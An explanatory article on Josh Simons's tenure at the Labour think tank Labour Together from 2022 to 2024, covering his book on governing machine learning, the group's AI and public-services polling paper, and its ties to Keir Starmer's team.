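# Josh Simons at Labour Together, 2022 to 2024: technology, the state and Starmer's team

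## Labour Together before Simons and how he rebuilt it

Josh Simons is a British political theorist and former Labour MP. He ran Labour Together, a think tank close to the Labour Party, from October 2022 until Labour selected him as its candidate for Makerfield in May 2024. Labour was then in opposition under Keir Starmer and well ahead in the polls, and it won the general election of July 2024. Simons brought expertise in artificial intelligence to an organisation that supplied the likely next government with policy, polling and people. He had written a doctorate and a book on how democracies should govern AI, and he had worked on AI at Facebook. He later served as minister for digital identity for a few weeks in early 2026. The think tank renamed itself ThinkLabour the same year.

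### From Common Good Labour to "Labour's Covenant"

John Clarke, a former director of Blue Labour, registered the organisation as Common Good Labour on 9 June 2015, a month after Labour lost a general election. Blue Labour is a small group that has argued since 2009 for a more conservative socialism built on family, work and place. George Eaton points out in *What does Labour Together want?* (2024) that the left-winger Jeremy Corbyn, who led the party until 2020, did not become leader until that September, although a popular story says Labour moderates founded the organisation to fight him. The founders soon renamed it Labour Together, partly because people confused it with Labour for the Common Good, a separate group of MPs nicknamed "The Resistance" in Westminster. By November three MPs, Jon Cruddas, Lisa Nandy and Steve Reed, formed its steering committee. Cruddas told Eaton that they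 wanted new ideas, conversation between MPs of different factions, and a party that did not split.

Morgan McSweeney, a Labour strategist, became director of Labour Together in 2017. Under him, the group publicly worked to build bridges between the party's factions while he privately prepared for the contest to succeed Corbyn. In LabourList's *Labour Together and the lost political art of bridge building* (2022), Hannah O'Rourke, whom McSweeney hired as programme manager, described discussions over shared meals, barbecues on the beach during party conference, and a meeting between the leaders of Progress and Momentum, which organised the party's right and left respectively. Adu (2023) reported in *Labour Together: The obscure thinktank that is setting new agenda* that Starmer saw a secret blueprint for winning over the membership a year before the 2019 election. McSweeney later ran Starmer's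 campaign, and Starmer won the leadership in April 2020.

O'Rourke then led the organisation, and its bridge-building side produced two large documents. The first was a review of the 2019 defeat. A commission drawn from across the party surveyed more than 11,000 members, interviewed candidates, ran focus groups, and published a report of about 200 pages that all the commissioners could agree on. The second was "Labour's Covenant", a plan for "national reconstruction" that Labour Together published in January 2022. Cruddas gave its history in *Who and what does Labour stand for?* (LabourList, 2022). More than 100 advisers, academics, journalists and politicians sat in ten working groups, which produced more than 50 papers across 40 webinars. Jonathan Rutherford, who had run Labour's policy review with Cruddas under Corbyn's predecessor, Ed Miliband, drew the results together.

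The Covenant proposed regional banks that lend only inside their own area, at least two elected employees on the board of every company with more than 50 staff, capital gains tax at income tax rates, and a "national nature service" offering training in work on the land. Opinion on the left was divided over whether this amounted to a programme. Stafford, in *Labour Together's Labour's Covenant*, thought it did not quite deliver the plan it promised, and saw it as a refreshed, somewhat more radical version of the communitarian politics already common among Labour MPs. Richard McNeill Douglas was less interested in its contents than in the fact that party moderates and Blue Labour outsiders, who had been estranged, had written it together.

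Cruddas did not mention AI, data or online public services in his launch article. Before Simons, the group was interested in technology mostly for campaigning. It had set up Campaign Lab, a network for testing new campaign methods, and urged the party to organise better online.

### Simons before the job

Simons, born in 1993, studied politics at Cambridge under the political economist Helen Thompson. In autumn 2015 he joined Corbyn's office as a policy adviser and left after seven months. He says he left because of the leadership's "persistent failure" to confront antisemitism. He told Eaton that colleagues put him in charge of relations with Jewish communities when they discovered he was Jewish, and that he later came back because Starmer had promised to rid the party of antisemitism.

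In between he took a doctorate in government at Harvard and stayed on as a research fellow. During the doctorate he was also a visiting research scientist at Facebook, where, according to his biography at the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, he helped to introduce processes for responsibly building machine learning systems, which find patterns in past data and use them to make predictions. In 2020 he and Dipayan Ghosh, a former Facebook policy adviser, argued for much heavier regulation of Facebook and Google in *Utilities for democracy*, published by Brookings. The paper disclosed that Simons was a paid consultant to Facebook's Responsible AI team.

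### The argument of "Algorithms for the People"

His dissertation, *Algorithms for the People* (2021), set out what he called a political theory of machine learning. Princeton University Press published a book of the same name in 2023, a few months into his time at Labour Together. Simons starts with what a healthy democracy requires and works out from there how a state should govern prediction tools, whereas much writing on the subject looks at what technology does to democracy. He focuses on tools that sort people or information, such as software that scores defendants for bail or families for the risk of child abuse, and the systems that rank posts on Facebook and results on Google.

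Such tools are political, he argues, because somebody has to choose what they predict and from which data, and those choices favour some people over others. *A More Equal Future?* (Simons and Frankel, 2022), a paper based on the book, gives the example of job advertisements. A social media company trains a model to show each user the adverts they are most likely to click. In the past, women clicked more on adverts for short-term service and office jobs, and men on adverts for longer-term manual jobs that paid better. The model learns this pattern and shows women the lower-paid jobs. Women then click on the adverts they see, and those clicks become new training data, which entrenches the gap even though nobody at the company intended it.

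In this example, the most effective way to narrow the gap is to give the model each user's gender so that it can correct for the skew in past clicks, but the company's lawyers say that American law forbids using gender to decide who sees which advert. Simons and Frankel trace the problem to two ideas within discrimination law. "Anti-classification" requires decision-makers to ignore traits such as race and sex, while "anti-subordination" requires them not to reinforce the power of one group over another. Both ideas rule out a shop sign that bars black customers, but they require opposite things in the advert case, and American courts have tended to favour anti-classification for half a century. The argument applies less fully to Britain, as Simons and Frankel concede in a footnote, because British law has narrowed less and its rules on indirect discrimination already take results into account.

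Simons would replace non-discrimination as the governing aim with political equality, meaning roughly that citizens can take part as equals in deciding how they live together. A review in Boston Review (2024) describes two proposals he bases on this aim. The first, an AI Equality Act, would require every institution that uses predictive tools to show reasonable efforts not to compound social inequalities, and in some settings to reduce them. Institutions would have this duty even before any individual had a case to bring. The second would make Facebook and Google "democratic utilities". Older public-utility law lets the state regulate private firms that provide services everyone depends on, such as water or electricity. But Simons sees a danger in giving state-appointed regulators control over the channels of public debate, so he adds citizens' assemblies and other bodies through which the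 public would help to design the rules. He would also put barriers between the platforms' basic services and their advertising income.

The same reviewer admires the book but raises a serious objection. Simons discusses a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of possible child maltreatment. A score above a threshold marks the case for mandatory follow-up, and a low one screens the case out unless a caseworker overrides it. He compares the tool with an imagined caseworker who has empathy, local knowledge and an understanding of the history of racism in American welfare. The reviewer replies that real caseworkers have bad days and biases, and that many poor families remember them as frightening. The fair comparison is between the tool and the service as it actually runs. How those two compare was the more practical question for a party that hoped to put AI into British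 public services, and Simons only partly answered it in a book mainly about restraining institutions.

### A relaunch with polling first

Simons described his plans for the job in a Guardian interview, which LabourList reported in November 2022 in *New head of Labour Together urges party to develop “coherent narrative”*. He said Labour needed "a few very focused policies", rather than a long list covering every area, and a story about the moment the country was in. He hoped to draw on his time in universities and the technology sector, and said Labour had to look outwards, understand the shifts in the world and learn to "harness them to win elections". The remarks LabourList quoted did not mention AI. At that stage, he seems to have taken from technology a habit of watching for large trends rather than a policy programme. He also said that Labour Together would work with Starmer's team and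 the shadow frontbench, and Rachel Reeves, the shadow chancellor, welcomed him by name.

LabourList still called the organisation an "activist network" in that report. Within a year Jayanetti, in *The new wonkocracy*, described it as an "overtly political think tank", and arguably the most influential of those around Labour. Eaton counted one employee in October 2022 and 34 by May 2024, in a network of nearly 80 that included policy fellows and board members. Wealthy donors paid for the expansion.

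Labour Together's staff page, *Our story*, from about spring 2024, lists 21 employees. Several of the senior staff had their own subject or function.

| Director of | Name | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Josh Williams | Co-founder of a speechwriting firm |
| Policy | Matthew Upton | Citizens Advice |
| Research | Christabel Cooper | Commercial data analysis, polling |
| Industrial strategy and clean energy | Virginia Sentance | Treasury, Cabinet Office, Foreign Office |
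| Technology | Kirsty Innes | Civil service, Tony Blair Institute |
| Geopolitics | Jon Garvie | Civil service, the consultancy Global Counsel |
| Constitutional change | Jess Sargeant | Institute for Government |

Technology was one of four policy subjects with a director, and Innes arrived in October 2023, a year into Simons's tenure. The page lists 21 names, compared with Eaton's 34. It may be a little older than Eaton's count, and it may also omit some of the staff Labour Together paid for in shadow ministers' offices.

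Besides its employees, Labour Together had 11 policy fellows and a 13-member advisory board. The fellows were experts who mostly kept other jobs, including Miatta Fahnbulleh, chief executive of the New Economics Foundation, and Morgan Wild, head of policy at Citizens Advice. The board included Thompson, Simons's old supervisor; Alan Milburn, a health secretary under Tony Blair; Geoff Mulgan, who had run Blair's strategy unit; and Sarah Hunter, a former policy director at Google's research arm X. It also reached beyond Labour to include Andrew Cooper, a pollster and unaffiliated member of the House of Lords who had been director of strategy in Downing Street.

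The new organisation differed from the old one mainly in its polling. Christabel Cooper told Jayanetti that the team polled each idea before recommending it, to see whether it would "fly" with two groups of voters Labour needed. The team called them "Workington Man", who wants an active state and is socially conservative, and "Stevenage Woman", who is near the middle of opinion on most issues. Chris Curtis, from the polling firm Opinium, and Fintan Smith, from YouGov, worked on the research. The team chose some topics itself and took others from the leadership. It kept to Reeves's spending rules, and Cooper said it would not pursue work it thought unhelpful to the leadership. The Institute for Public Policy Research, an older left-leaning think tank where Simons had once worked, could not have operated this way because charity law bars it from party politics.

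All this fits poorly with Simons's book, which argued that people affected by a decision should take part in every step of making it. Jayanetti found that Labour Together gave limited attention to engaging such people directly and relied on experts, who might or might not have done that research themselves. A poll of target voters measures what they will accept but gives them no part in designing policy. However, the job was to win an election, and the book was not written as a guide to doing that.

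### The dispute over "Labour's Covenant"

The people who had made the Covenant were the most unhappy with the relaunch. In *What is Labour Together?*, Rutherford (2023) wrote that O'Rourke "was replaced", that the old website and the Covenant's archive came down, and that the well-funded organisation that followed answered to the leader's office. Eaton also reported that the Covenant was removed from the site. Cruddas called the reset "necessary and understandable" but told Eaton that Labour Together had lost the places where the party could argue internally and find new ideas, which it would badly need in government.

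Rutherford has a stake in this account because he wrote the document up, and parts of what he says are open to question. LabourList reported that O'Rourke left to help run Campaign Lab, and her farewell article made no complaint about leaving, though she wrote that Labour had never been about "one leader, one person or one faction". Rutherford also insists that there was "no secrecy in our work", which is hard to reconcile with the blueprint Starmer saw before 2019. By his own account, the trouble began before Simons arrived. The Covenant was meant to start a debate in the shadow cabinet, but with the Conservatives collapsing, Starmer's team did not want one, and the project's intended readers had already put it aside when Simons took over.

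Still, an archive costs almost nothing to keep online, so taking it down looks like a decision about what the organisation wanted to be. *Our story* also suggests this. It lists Cruddas among the MPs who built Labour Together and "fought to make Labour electable again", and credits the group with uniting the party behind Starmer, but leaves out both Blue Labour and the Covenant.

Simons gave his answer to Eaton in May 2024, in a Millbank Tower office with an Obama-style print of Starmer on the wall. "Why not be transparent and clear about our politics?" he asked. "We want Labour in power." He argued that an organisation that said so, and declared its donations to the Electoral Commission, could do political things that others could not. This has some force as a reply to people who found Labour Together shadowy, and it was more candid than the group had been about itself while McSweeney was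 planning a leadership campaign. But it does not answer Cruddas's point, because a think tank can be open about wanting its party to win and still leave no room for argument about what the party should do afterwards.

Simons thought that anyone who expected New Labour or Blue Labour to generate a programme for the 2020s was not taking the novelty of the moment seriously enough. Asked what defined Labour Together instead, he told Eaton that the three most important subjects were living costs, immigration and border control, and crime and anti-social behaviour, a list that did not include technology.

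## The technology team and its case on AI and public services

Kirsty Innes became Labour Together's director of technology in October 2023. Labour Together described her job on its staff page as helping to develop "an ambitious tech policy agenda for the next Labour Government". She had spent the previous four years at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), the former prime minister's policy organisation, working on how technology could improve public services. Laurel Boxall joined her as technology adviser after a master's degree at Cambridge. Boxall specialised in public attitudes to technology, particularly AI.

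Two of the policy fellows, Emily Middleton and Chris Fleming, were partners at Public Digital, a consultancy. Mike Bracken, the first head of the Government Digital Service, founded the firm with his former deputy Tom Loosemore, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the government's new digital broom sweep the civil service clean*. Middleton led its international practice and had advised governments, UN agencies and development banks on digital public services. Fleming led its healthcare practice and had worked at NHS Digital on the NHS App, the 111 online service and the registry for vaccine trials.

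The team therefore knew a lot about putting public services online, but their biographies list no work on the safety of advanced AI. Simons had a background in AI, but his name is not on the one paper the team published while he was director.

### "AI-pocalypse? No."

That paper came out in November 2023, as Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Much of the attention around the summit went to existential risk, the possibility that AI could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. In *AI-pocalypse?*, Middleton and Innes argued that Sunak was focusing on the wrong problem. They wrote that technology was already changing jobs and services, and that the country needed a policy that began with working families' hopes and fears.

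Their evidence was a new Labour Together poll, which fitted Simons's plan for the organisation. In his foreword to *Red Shift*, the organisation's report on how Labour could win, he had promised to turn its attention from party members to "the values and attitudes of the voters we need to persuade".

Most respondents (53%) saw more opportunity than risk in technology in general, while 10% saw more risk. Even among over-65s, the split was 49% to 11%. But 46% were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 11% were more excited than concerned. When asked about particular dangers, respondents were most often concerned that AI could spread misinformation (82%), that it would cost jobs (73%), and that employers would use it to monitor or control people at work (72%), with existential risk fourth.

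Attitudes changed again when people were asked about specific uses in public services. Support was 69% for AI that helps hospitals predict admissions and manage beds, 68% for using it to identify tax avoiders, and 65% for using it to help the Department for Work and Pensions uncover fraud. Middleton and Innes report that usefulness outweighed concern for every use they tested. They base their political advice on this result, since voters who dislike AI in the abstract may still welcome it when it does a visible job in a service they rely on.

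Much of what the rest of the paper proposes needs no AI. Among respondents, 80% thought secure sharing of medical records would be beneficial, 71% said the same of personalised online learning for children, and 68% of digital self-referral to specialists. A third cared more about speaking to a human than about convenience. Middleton and Innes argue that good online services help those people too, because they reduce "failure demand", the calls and complaints from people who cannot get a service to work. If people who are happy online can finish the job there, staff have more time for everyone else. The paper's health examples are also mundane. Patients miss about 15.4 million NHS appointments a year, and in one trust the main reason was that they did not know they had one. Hospitals in Newcastle had failed to send 24,000 letters because of a computer error.

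The most ambitious idea in the paper is "Tell Us Once", a commitment that government will never ask a citizen for the same piece of information twice. Estonia pioneered it. Someone who moves house would give the new address to one department, and the others would get it through a secure exchange of data. Britain already does something like this for deaths. A family can report one to most government organisations in a single step, and hundreds of thousands of people do so each year. Middleton and Innes say the model has spread so little because it takes a huge amount of coordination, and because one department may have to pay for a system that saves money for several others. They ask for stronger ministerial support, better data-sharing and clearer incentives for departments to work together. In the poll, 64% thought the commitment would be beneficial.

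All of this depends on people letting the state handle their data, and the figures on that were much worse. While 64% trusted the NHS with their data, only 39% trusted central government, and the same share trusted local government. 71% worried that their information might leak or reach the wrong people, and 69% worried about identity fraud. According to the paper, local councils often feel they lack the money and expertise to clean their data and share it safely with central government.

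Middleton and Innes ended with four questions for Labour Together to explore over the following weeks and months. They asked how a Labour government could build teams with the skills and powers to transform public services digitally, how it could earn trust in the way it uses and shares data, how it could help ordinary working people gain digital skills, and how towns and regions could share in the economic benefits of technology. None of the questions mentions AI, and none is about regulating technology companies. On skills, Middleton and Innes wanted government to make more use of private firms and praised Google for training more than a million people. Simons's book had proposed regulating Google as a public utility.

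### How far the poll supports the argument

The poll is hard to check because Middleton and Innes do not name the pollster or give the sample size or dates. The archive in Labour Together's *Polling Methodology* goes back only to February 2024, so it does not include the tables, and the published material does not give the question wording or subgroup sizes. An outside firm probably did the fieldwork, since Labour Together announced its new internal polling capacity the following March and, according to posts in its *Insights*, was using YouGov for other surveys in late 2023.

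Other surveys support the finding about specific uses. The Tony Blair Institute, which is not neutral on this subject, cites work by the government, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute in which people were more positive about well-defined uses of AI with tangible benefits. Their comfort also depended on safeguards such as data security and human oversight.

Just before the summit, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2023) reported that 32% of employed adults thought AI could put their own job at risk, less than half the 73% who were concerned about job losses in Labour Together's poll. It also reported that 28% thought AI could make their job easier. The two polls are compatible, because a person can worry about job losses across the country and still feel fairly safe at work. But a party that planned around the 73% might overestimate how many voters expected AI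 to hurt them personally.

The paper also gives no percentage for existential risk. That worry came fourth, behind one that 72% of voters shared, so the figure could be 70% or 30%. At 70%, most voters would have been worried about the subject of the summit, and Middleton and Innes would have had much less reason to contrast voters with Sunak.

Two of the paper's figures are also in tension. 64% of respondents liked "Tell Us Once", which works only if departments pass data to one another, and 58% were concerned about departments sharing their data inappropriately and without their knowledge. If both figures come from the same sample, at least 22% of respondents must hold both views. The two views can be consistent, because much of the fear is about secrecy. A system that showed each citizen which department had looked at which data, and why, would address a good part of it. Middleton and Innes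 see that trust has to come first, but they leave the design of such a system as one of their listed questions.

The 65% who approved of using AI to detect benefit fraud were voters at large, rather than the claimants it would score. A wrong forecast of hospital beds leaves a ward short, but a wrong fraud score can put an innocent claimant under investigation. Simons's book was largely about software that scores people in this way. Middleton and Innes mention recent evidence of bias and misuse of AI in the public sector, but only as a reason why the public distrusts the state with data.

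### The case for the summit

More than 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress, shared Labour Together's complaint. They signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity that large technology companies would dominate, the Morning Star reported. The objection to who attended is strong, and more convincing than the paper's objection to what they discussed.

A ranking of public worries does not measure the size of the risks. People may put misinformation first because they see it every week. How much a risk matters depends on how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that killed everyone in Britain means nearly 70,000 expected deaths. Middleton and Innes call such scenarios worthy of science fiction, but they neither estimate the chance of a catastrophe nor argue that it is negligible. The "No" in their title refers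 to what voters fear most, but readers could easily think it refers to the danger itself.

The summit's defenders could also point out that regulating AI requires working with other governments, because a company can train a model in one country and release it everywhere. Whitehall and the NHS can work on sending hospital letters on time without that cooperation. A government could do both, and Middleton and Innes accept that Sunak's white paper had acknowledged the more immediate risks earlier that year. Sunak also announced a new AI safety institute to research and test the technology. Labour kept it after winning power and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

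Public opinion was less favourable to the paper than the paper implied. YouGov polled voters on 18 and 19 October 2023 for Control AI, a campaign group that wants tighter regulation. According to Control AI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation*, 60% thought public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging and 78% supported a global watchdog. Campaign groups choose their poll questions with a purpose, as party think tanks do. Still, the two polls together suggest that voters worried most about misinformation and jobs and also wanted governments to deal with the extreme risks.

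Labour's frontbench took those risks more seriously than the paper did. Later that month, Dawood reported in *Will Labour grasp the opportunities of new technology?* that Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, planned to regulate the developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to report on their work, test for safety and limit the unintended spread of dangerous technology. Kyle complained that Sunak had fallen behind the United States and the European Union on real safeguards, whereas Labour's think tank criticised Sunak for dwelling on advanced AI. Innes told Dawood that Labour was more interested in improving lives now than in "what might happen in 50 years' time".

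Innes had views on regulation that the paper left out. She wanted more agile regulators and pointed to financial services, where firms can test new products in a "sandbox", a controlled setting supervised by a regulator. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute put more weight on acting quickly. He told Dawood that a technology becomes much harder to regulate once it is part of the economy, as governments had found with social media.

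Three years later the paper's concern with work looks well placed. In June 2026, 54% of UK adults were worried about employment, up 13 percentage points in a year, according to the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* (2026). That figure includes worries unrelated to AI, such as a slow labour market. King's College London found that 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI. In research by the think tank IPPR, one worker in 25 reported having already lost a job because of AI, and half said they had no say in how their employer uses it. Workers also told IPPR that surveillance, the third-ranked worry in Labour Together's poll, was getting worse. These surveys rely on what people feel and report, so they cannot show how many jobs AI has removed.

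The paper's dismissal of extreme risk has aged badly. Middleton and Innes treated the dangers of very capable AI as belonging to a distant future. Within two and a half years, AI companies were deciding that some of their own products were too powerful to release publicly, as LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* noted in April 2026. The article also urged the left to drop the idea that AI was a marketing ploy, though Middleton and Innes had never held that idea.

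Middleton and Innes's practical warnings hold up better. They had written about data and skills before Labour took office, and Critch and Luke (2025), in *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda*, count poor data and skills shortages among the main obstacles to the AI plans Labour has since promised, alongside limits on computing power and energy.

### One technology paper in eleven

If Labour Together turned decisively to technology under Simons, its publications should show it. Its two lists titled *Reports & Insights* together contain 11 papers that appear to date from his time there.

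| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Voters | *Red Shift* |
| Economy and living costs | *A New Business Model for Britain*; *From Security Comes Hope*; *Building a New Britain*; *National Securonomics*; *The Cost-of-Living Crisis is Not Over* |
| Migration | *Migration in the Age of Insecurity* |
| House of Lords | *A Peerless Democracy* |
| Schools | *Broad and Bold* |
| Foreign policy | *Progressive Realist Peacemaking* |
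| Technology | *AI-pocalypse? No.* |

The lists show no other technology paper between November 2023 and the election in July 2024, so Labour Together published no full answer to any of the four questions. Its shorter posts from those months cover asylum, the Rwanda policy, gender rights, the school curriculum and the size of Labour's lead. Two monthly newsletters may have touched on technology, but no title mentions it. The archive's polls from February to April 2024 are on subjects such as Nigel Farage, standards among MPs and the timing of the election.

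Simons's three priorities were living costs, crime and migration. He told Eaton that a centre-left government that failed on any of them would find re-election very difficult. In a New Statesman article that month (2024), he defended New Labour as a project to bring the party back to working people.

Technology became much more prominent after he left. Jonathan Ashworth, a former shadow cabinet minister, became chief executive after the election. In late 2024 he wrote a memo, *Rewiring the state means getting to grips with AI*, urging the new head of the civil service to embed technology across Whitehall. Four of the first 14 numbered memos that Labour Together listed from that autumn onwards were about AI or digital identity. One of them described the organisation as a long-standing supporter of digital ID, although Labour Together had published no paper on the subject under Simons.

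In June 2025, Labour Together published *BritCard* (Innes, Wild and Boxall, 2025), which proposed a mandatory digital identity, free to everyone with the right to live or work in Britain. People would keep it on their smartphones, and employers and landlords would check it with a free app. The Home Office would record each successful check. Officials could then compare those records with employees' tax records and a planned database of landlords to find employers and landlords who had skipped the check. *BritCard* put the additional cost at between £140 million and £400 million.

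This time Labour Together published the details of its poll, which covered 1,912 adults in February 2025. Around 80% supported the credential for checking the right to work. Asked about the advantages of a digital identity, 29% chose deterring people from coming to work illegally, another 29% chose reducing access to public services by people not entitled to them, and only 7% chose making public services more efficient. Some of that gap comes from the question, which presented the identity as a tool for managing migration. Even so, the argument had changed considerably since 2023, when Middleton and Innes promoted data-sharing as a way to spare people from filling in the same form twice. *BritCard* treats better services as a later benefit, and its main argument is border control, one of Simons's three areas. Trust remained a concern, with 40% naming misuse by a future government as a risk.

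Starmer announced a digital ID for right-to-work checks in September 2025, and Andy Burnham dropped the plan after replacing him as prime minister in 2026. Dunlop and Rutter's *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising* blames a rushed and secretive process with no budget. It also says ministers never explained why employers in the shadow economy would check a digital ID more carefully than paper documents. *BritCard* only partly answers that objection, because an employer who pays in cash and keeps no records would not appear in the tax data either.

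Two other later papers were about state capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out what it decides. *Britain's Bottlenecks*, as Labour Together summarises it, named three obstacles to change: wealth and power concentrated in Whitehall and the south-east, pressure on the public finances, and a state too bound by rules to deliver. In *A progressive case for state reform*, Morgan Wild and Peter Hyman called for a "dynamic state" with less central planning of government. None of the 11 papers from Simons's time had that focus. *AI-pocalypse?* came closest, with passages on why departments struggle to share data and pay for common systems.

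A count of papers probably understates the work, however, because Middleton worked inside the party in the months before the election. Public Digital lent her to Labour from January 2024 until polling day, 4 July. According to the extract from her CV in DSIT's *Internal review* (2024), which the science and technology department released under freedom of information law, Labour recruited her to lead its policy work on "digital public services reform". That subject was very close to the first of the four questions she and Innes had asked in November.

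## Links with Starmer's team before and after the election

Eaton reported that by May 2024 Labour Together was also funding staff in the offices of nine members of the shadow cabinet, the senior opposition MPs who each follow one government department. He named eight: Rachel Reeves, David Lammy, Yvette Cooper, Shabana Mahmood, John Healey, Darren Jones, Nick Thomas-Symonds and Louise Haigh. The ninth was probably Angela Rayner, the deputy leader. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests*, she declared support from a Labour Together staff member from 11 January to 12 July 2024, valued at £31,800.

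### Staff, papers and polls

The arrangements varied by office. Mahmood, then shadow justice secretary, had someone for two days a week, worth £11,056, according to TheyWorkForYou. Reeves declared "research and writing services" worth £31,698.36 between June 2023 and February 2024, according to Parallel Parliament, another site that republishes parliamentary records.

Eaton named four of the people involved. Nick Garland wrote Reeves's Mais Lecture on the economy, and Danny Shaw, a former journalist, worked for Cooper. Jon Garvie worked in Lammy's office and Jess Sargeant in Thomas-Symonds's. Labour Together's staff page also lists Garvie and Sargeant as its directors of geopolitics and constitutional change respectively, so two of the four people who ran a policy subject at the think tank were working for the shadow ministers who covered it. Shadow ministers have no civil servants, and someone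 who drafts their speeches every week probably influences their thinking more than someone who sends them a report. Simons defended paying for this, telling Eaton that "talent is everything in politics and talent costs money."

The papers are weaker evidence of Labour Together's influence than they look, because the ideas in them already belonged, at least in part, to the politicians. Reeves wrote *A New Business Model for Britain* herself to make her case for economic security and a more active state, and Labour Together published it in May 2023. Jayanetti took it as a sign of the think tank's influence, but Reeves, then shadow chancellor, could equally have been using a friendly publisher. *Progressive Realist Peacemaking* similarly set out Lammy's approach to foreign policy. Labour Together helped to develop and promote both politicians' ideas.

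Labour Together's polling also influenced which policies it recommended. Christabel Cooper, the research director, told Jayanetti that the team was always asking "what is the best policy that will also get Labour elected?" An idea that "Stevenage Woman" disliked was unlikely to become a recommendation, however good experts thought it was. The work in 2023 covered economic security, planning reform, which services people wanted devolved, and how to appeal to women, but not technology or Brexit. The voter groups covered England and Wales but not Scotland.

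Tribune (2024), a magazine of the Labour left, argued that this kind of politics amounted to offering target voters "scapegoating" policies, such as ones aimed at migrants, and giving big corporations public contracts or subsidies. It also complained that ordinary party members could not join Labour Together. The first charge is harsh, since a poll can also stop a party from adopting a cruel policy that voters would dislike. The second is correct, and it matters more because the group had once surveyed thousands of members about why Labour lost.

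Cooper's account also makes Labour Together's influence hard to measure, because her team took some of its topics from the leadership. When the think tank and Starmer agreed, it may have started from his position. An unnamed shadow minister told Jayanetti that think tanks were usually less useful for "the big new idea" than for working out how to carry a policy through, a more modest kind of influence for which there is better evidence.

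### Standing with the leadership

Journalists described the organisation in increasingly dramatic terms. In October 2023 the headline on Adu's Guardian profile called it an "obscure thinktank". The same month Eleni Courea wrote in Politico that it was guiding Starmer's path to power. She reported that it had significant contact with McSweeney, by then Labour's campaign director, and with the strategy director, Deborah Mattinson, and the policy chief, Stuart Ingham. By May 2024 the Financial Times had profiled it in *Labour's fast-growing think-tank lays groundwork for government* (Pickard, Fisher and Gross, 2024), under a subheading that called its team a "praetorian guard". Eaton reported two more nicknames, "the provisional wing of Starmerism" and "Morgan McSweeney's Wagner group".

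Accounts of Labour Together's influence need some caution, because a think tank's friends and enemies both have reason to exaggerate it. Cruddas, who left in summer 2023, complained of "a lot of 'boasting'" about its work within the party. The overlap in personnel is better evidence of its links with Starmer's team. Politico noted that nearly all the MPs credited with building Labour Together since 2017 now sat in Starmer's top team. Graeme Cooke, a member of the advisory board, was also the party's senior adviser on work and pensions, according to Labour Together's staff page, and the director of operations, Terrie McCann, had come from Labour's fundraising team.

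Simons's selection as a candidate is further evidence that Starmer's team trusted him. When Eaton's interview appeared on 20 May 2024, Simons was looking for a seat, and some people expected him to get a political job in Downing Street if he didn't find one. Sunak called the election two days later. On 29 May Labour chose Simons for Makerfield, in Greater Manchester, where Yvonne Fovargue was retiring.

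Local members had little say in the choice of candidate. LabourList (2024) reported that panels of three people from the National Executive Committee (NEC), Labour's governing body, were choosing candidates for about 20 seats that week. One observer called it a "big night of parachutes", meaning candidates brought in from outside the area. Neal Lawson, who runs the campaign group Compass, said the leadership had waited until the last minute to "impose their cronies". A party source replied that a surprise election made emergency procedures necessary.

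The party was right that time was short, because nominations were due to close within days, but that does not explain who benefited. By early June, seven of the 31 NEC members who were not already MPs had been selected, according to LabourList (2024). Former aides to Starmer and Reeves also got seats. The panels chose some people from outside politics, including an RAF officer and an NHS worker, but Simons was clearly an insider.

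He won the seat in July. Four other Labour Together staff or policy fellows became MPs at the same election: Miatta Fahnbulleh, Hamish Falconer, Chris Curtis and Gordon McKee. Curtis and Falconer had been candidates for months by then, so the last-minute panels explain only some of these selections. The selections show that the people running Labour trusted Simons and wanted him in Parliament. They are much weaker evidence that anyone had taken up his organisation's ideas, especially on technology.

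### Rivals in technology policy

Labour Together was much less central to Labour's technology policy than to its economics or electoral strategy. Sifted's *The brains behind UK Labour's tech policy* (October 2023) ranked the people shaping that policy, after asking Labour politicians, press officers and think-tankers. The "core" included party advisers and frontbenchers such as Reeves, Jones and Peter Kyle, the new shadow science secretary. Innes was in the "second orbit", along with Jeegar Kakkad of TBI, two technology lobbyists, and two entrepreneurs who had helped write a review of start-up funding for Labour.

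Innes had joined Labour Together only that month, so she must have been listed more for her reputation and expected role than for anything she had done there. Sifted's account of policy also gave more attention to the start-up review than to any think tank's work. Reeves had commissioned the review, and it informed much of the party's thinking on small companies.

TBI had been in the field for longer. Kakkad kept his job there while working part-time as a strategic policy adviser to Labour, tasked with finding ways for technology and research to drive growth. Starmer gave a keynote speech at TBI's conference in July 2023. In 2022, TBI had suggested a target of 70% home ownership, and Starmer adopted the same target some months later, though Jayanetti left open whether one led to the other. TBI refused to tell him whom it talked to, saying these conversations had to stay private, so the list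 of its known links is probably incomplete. Labour Together, by contrast, openly advertised its closeness to the party.

Kyle's declarations on TheyWorkForYou from August 2023 to May 2024 list no support from Labour Together. Two technology firms lent him staff, and TBI paid for him to attend a short programme on science and technology policy in Brussels.

| Shadow minister | Donor | Support | Declared value |
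|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves | Labour Together | Research and writing, June 2023 to February 2024 | £31,698 |
| Rayner | Labour Together | One member of staff, January to July 2024 | £31,800 |
| Mahmood | Labour Together | One member of staff, two days a week | £11,056 |
| Kyle | Public Digital | Secondee, four days a week, January to July 2024 | £66,560 |
| Kyle | Faculty AI | Secondee, one day a week, May and June 2024 | £36,000 |
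| Kyle | TBI | Brussels trip, October 2023 | £1,694 |

Kyle's two secondees were recorded as worth more than the help Labour Together gave Reeves, Rayner and Mahmood combined. But the values are a poor guide to the amount of work, because Public Digital's figure comes to about £640 a day and that of Faculty, an AI company, comes to £4,000 or more. The table does show that Kyle, the shadow minister responsible for AI and digital government, got his extra staff from companies working in those fields.

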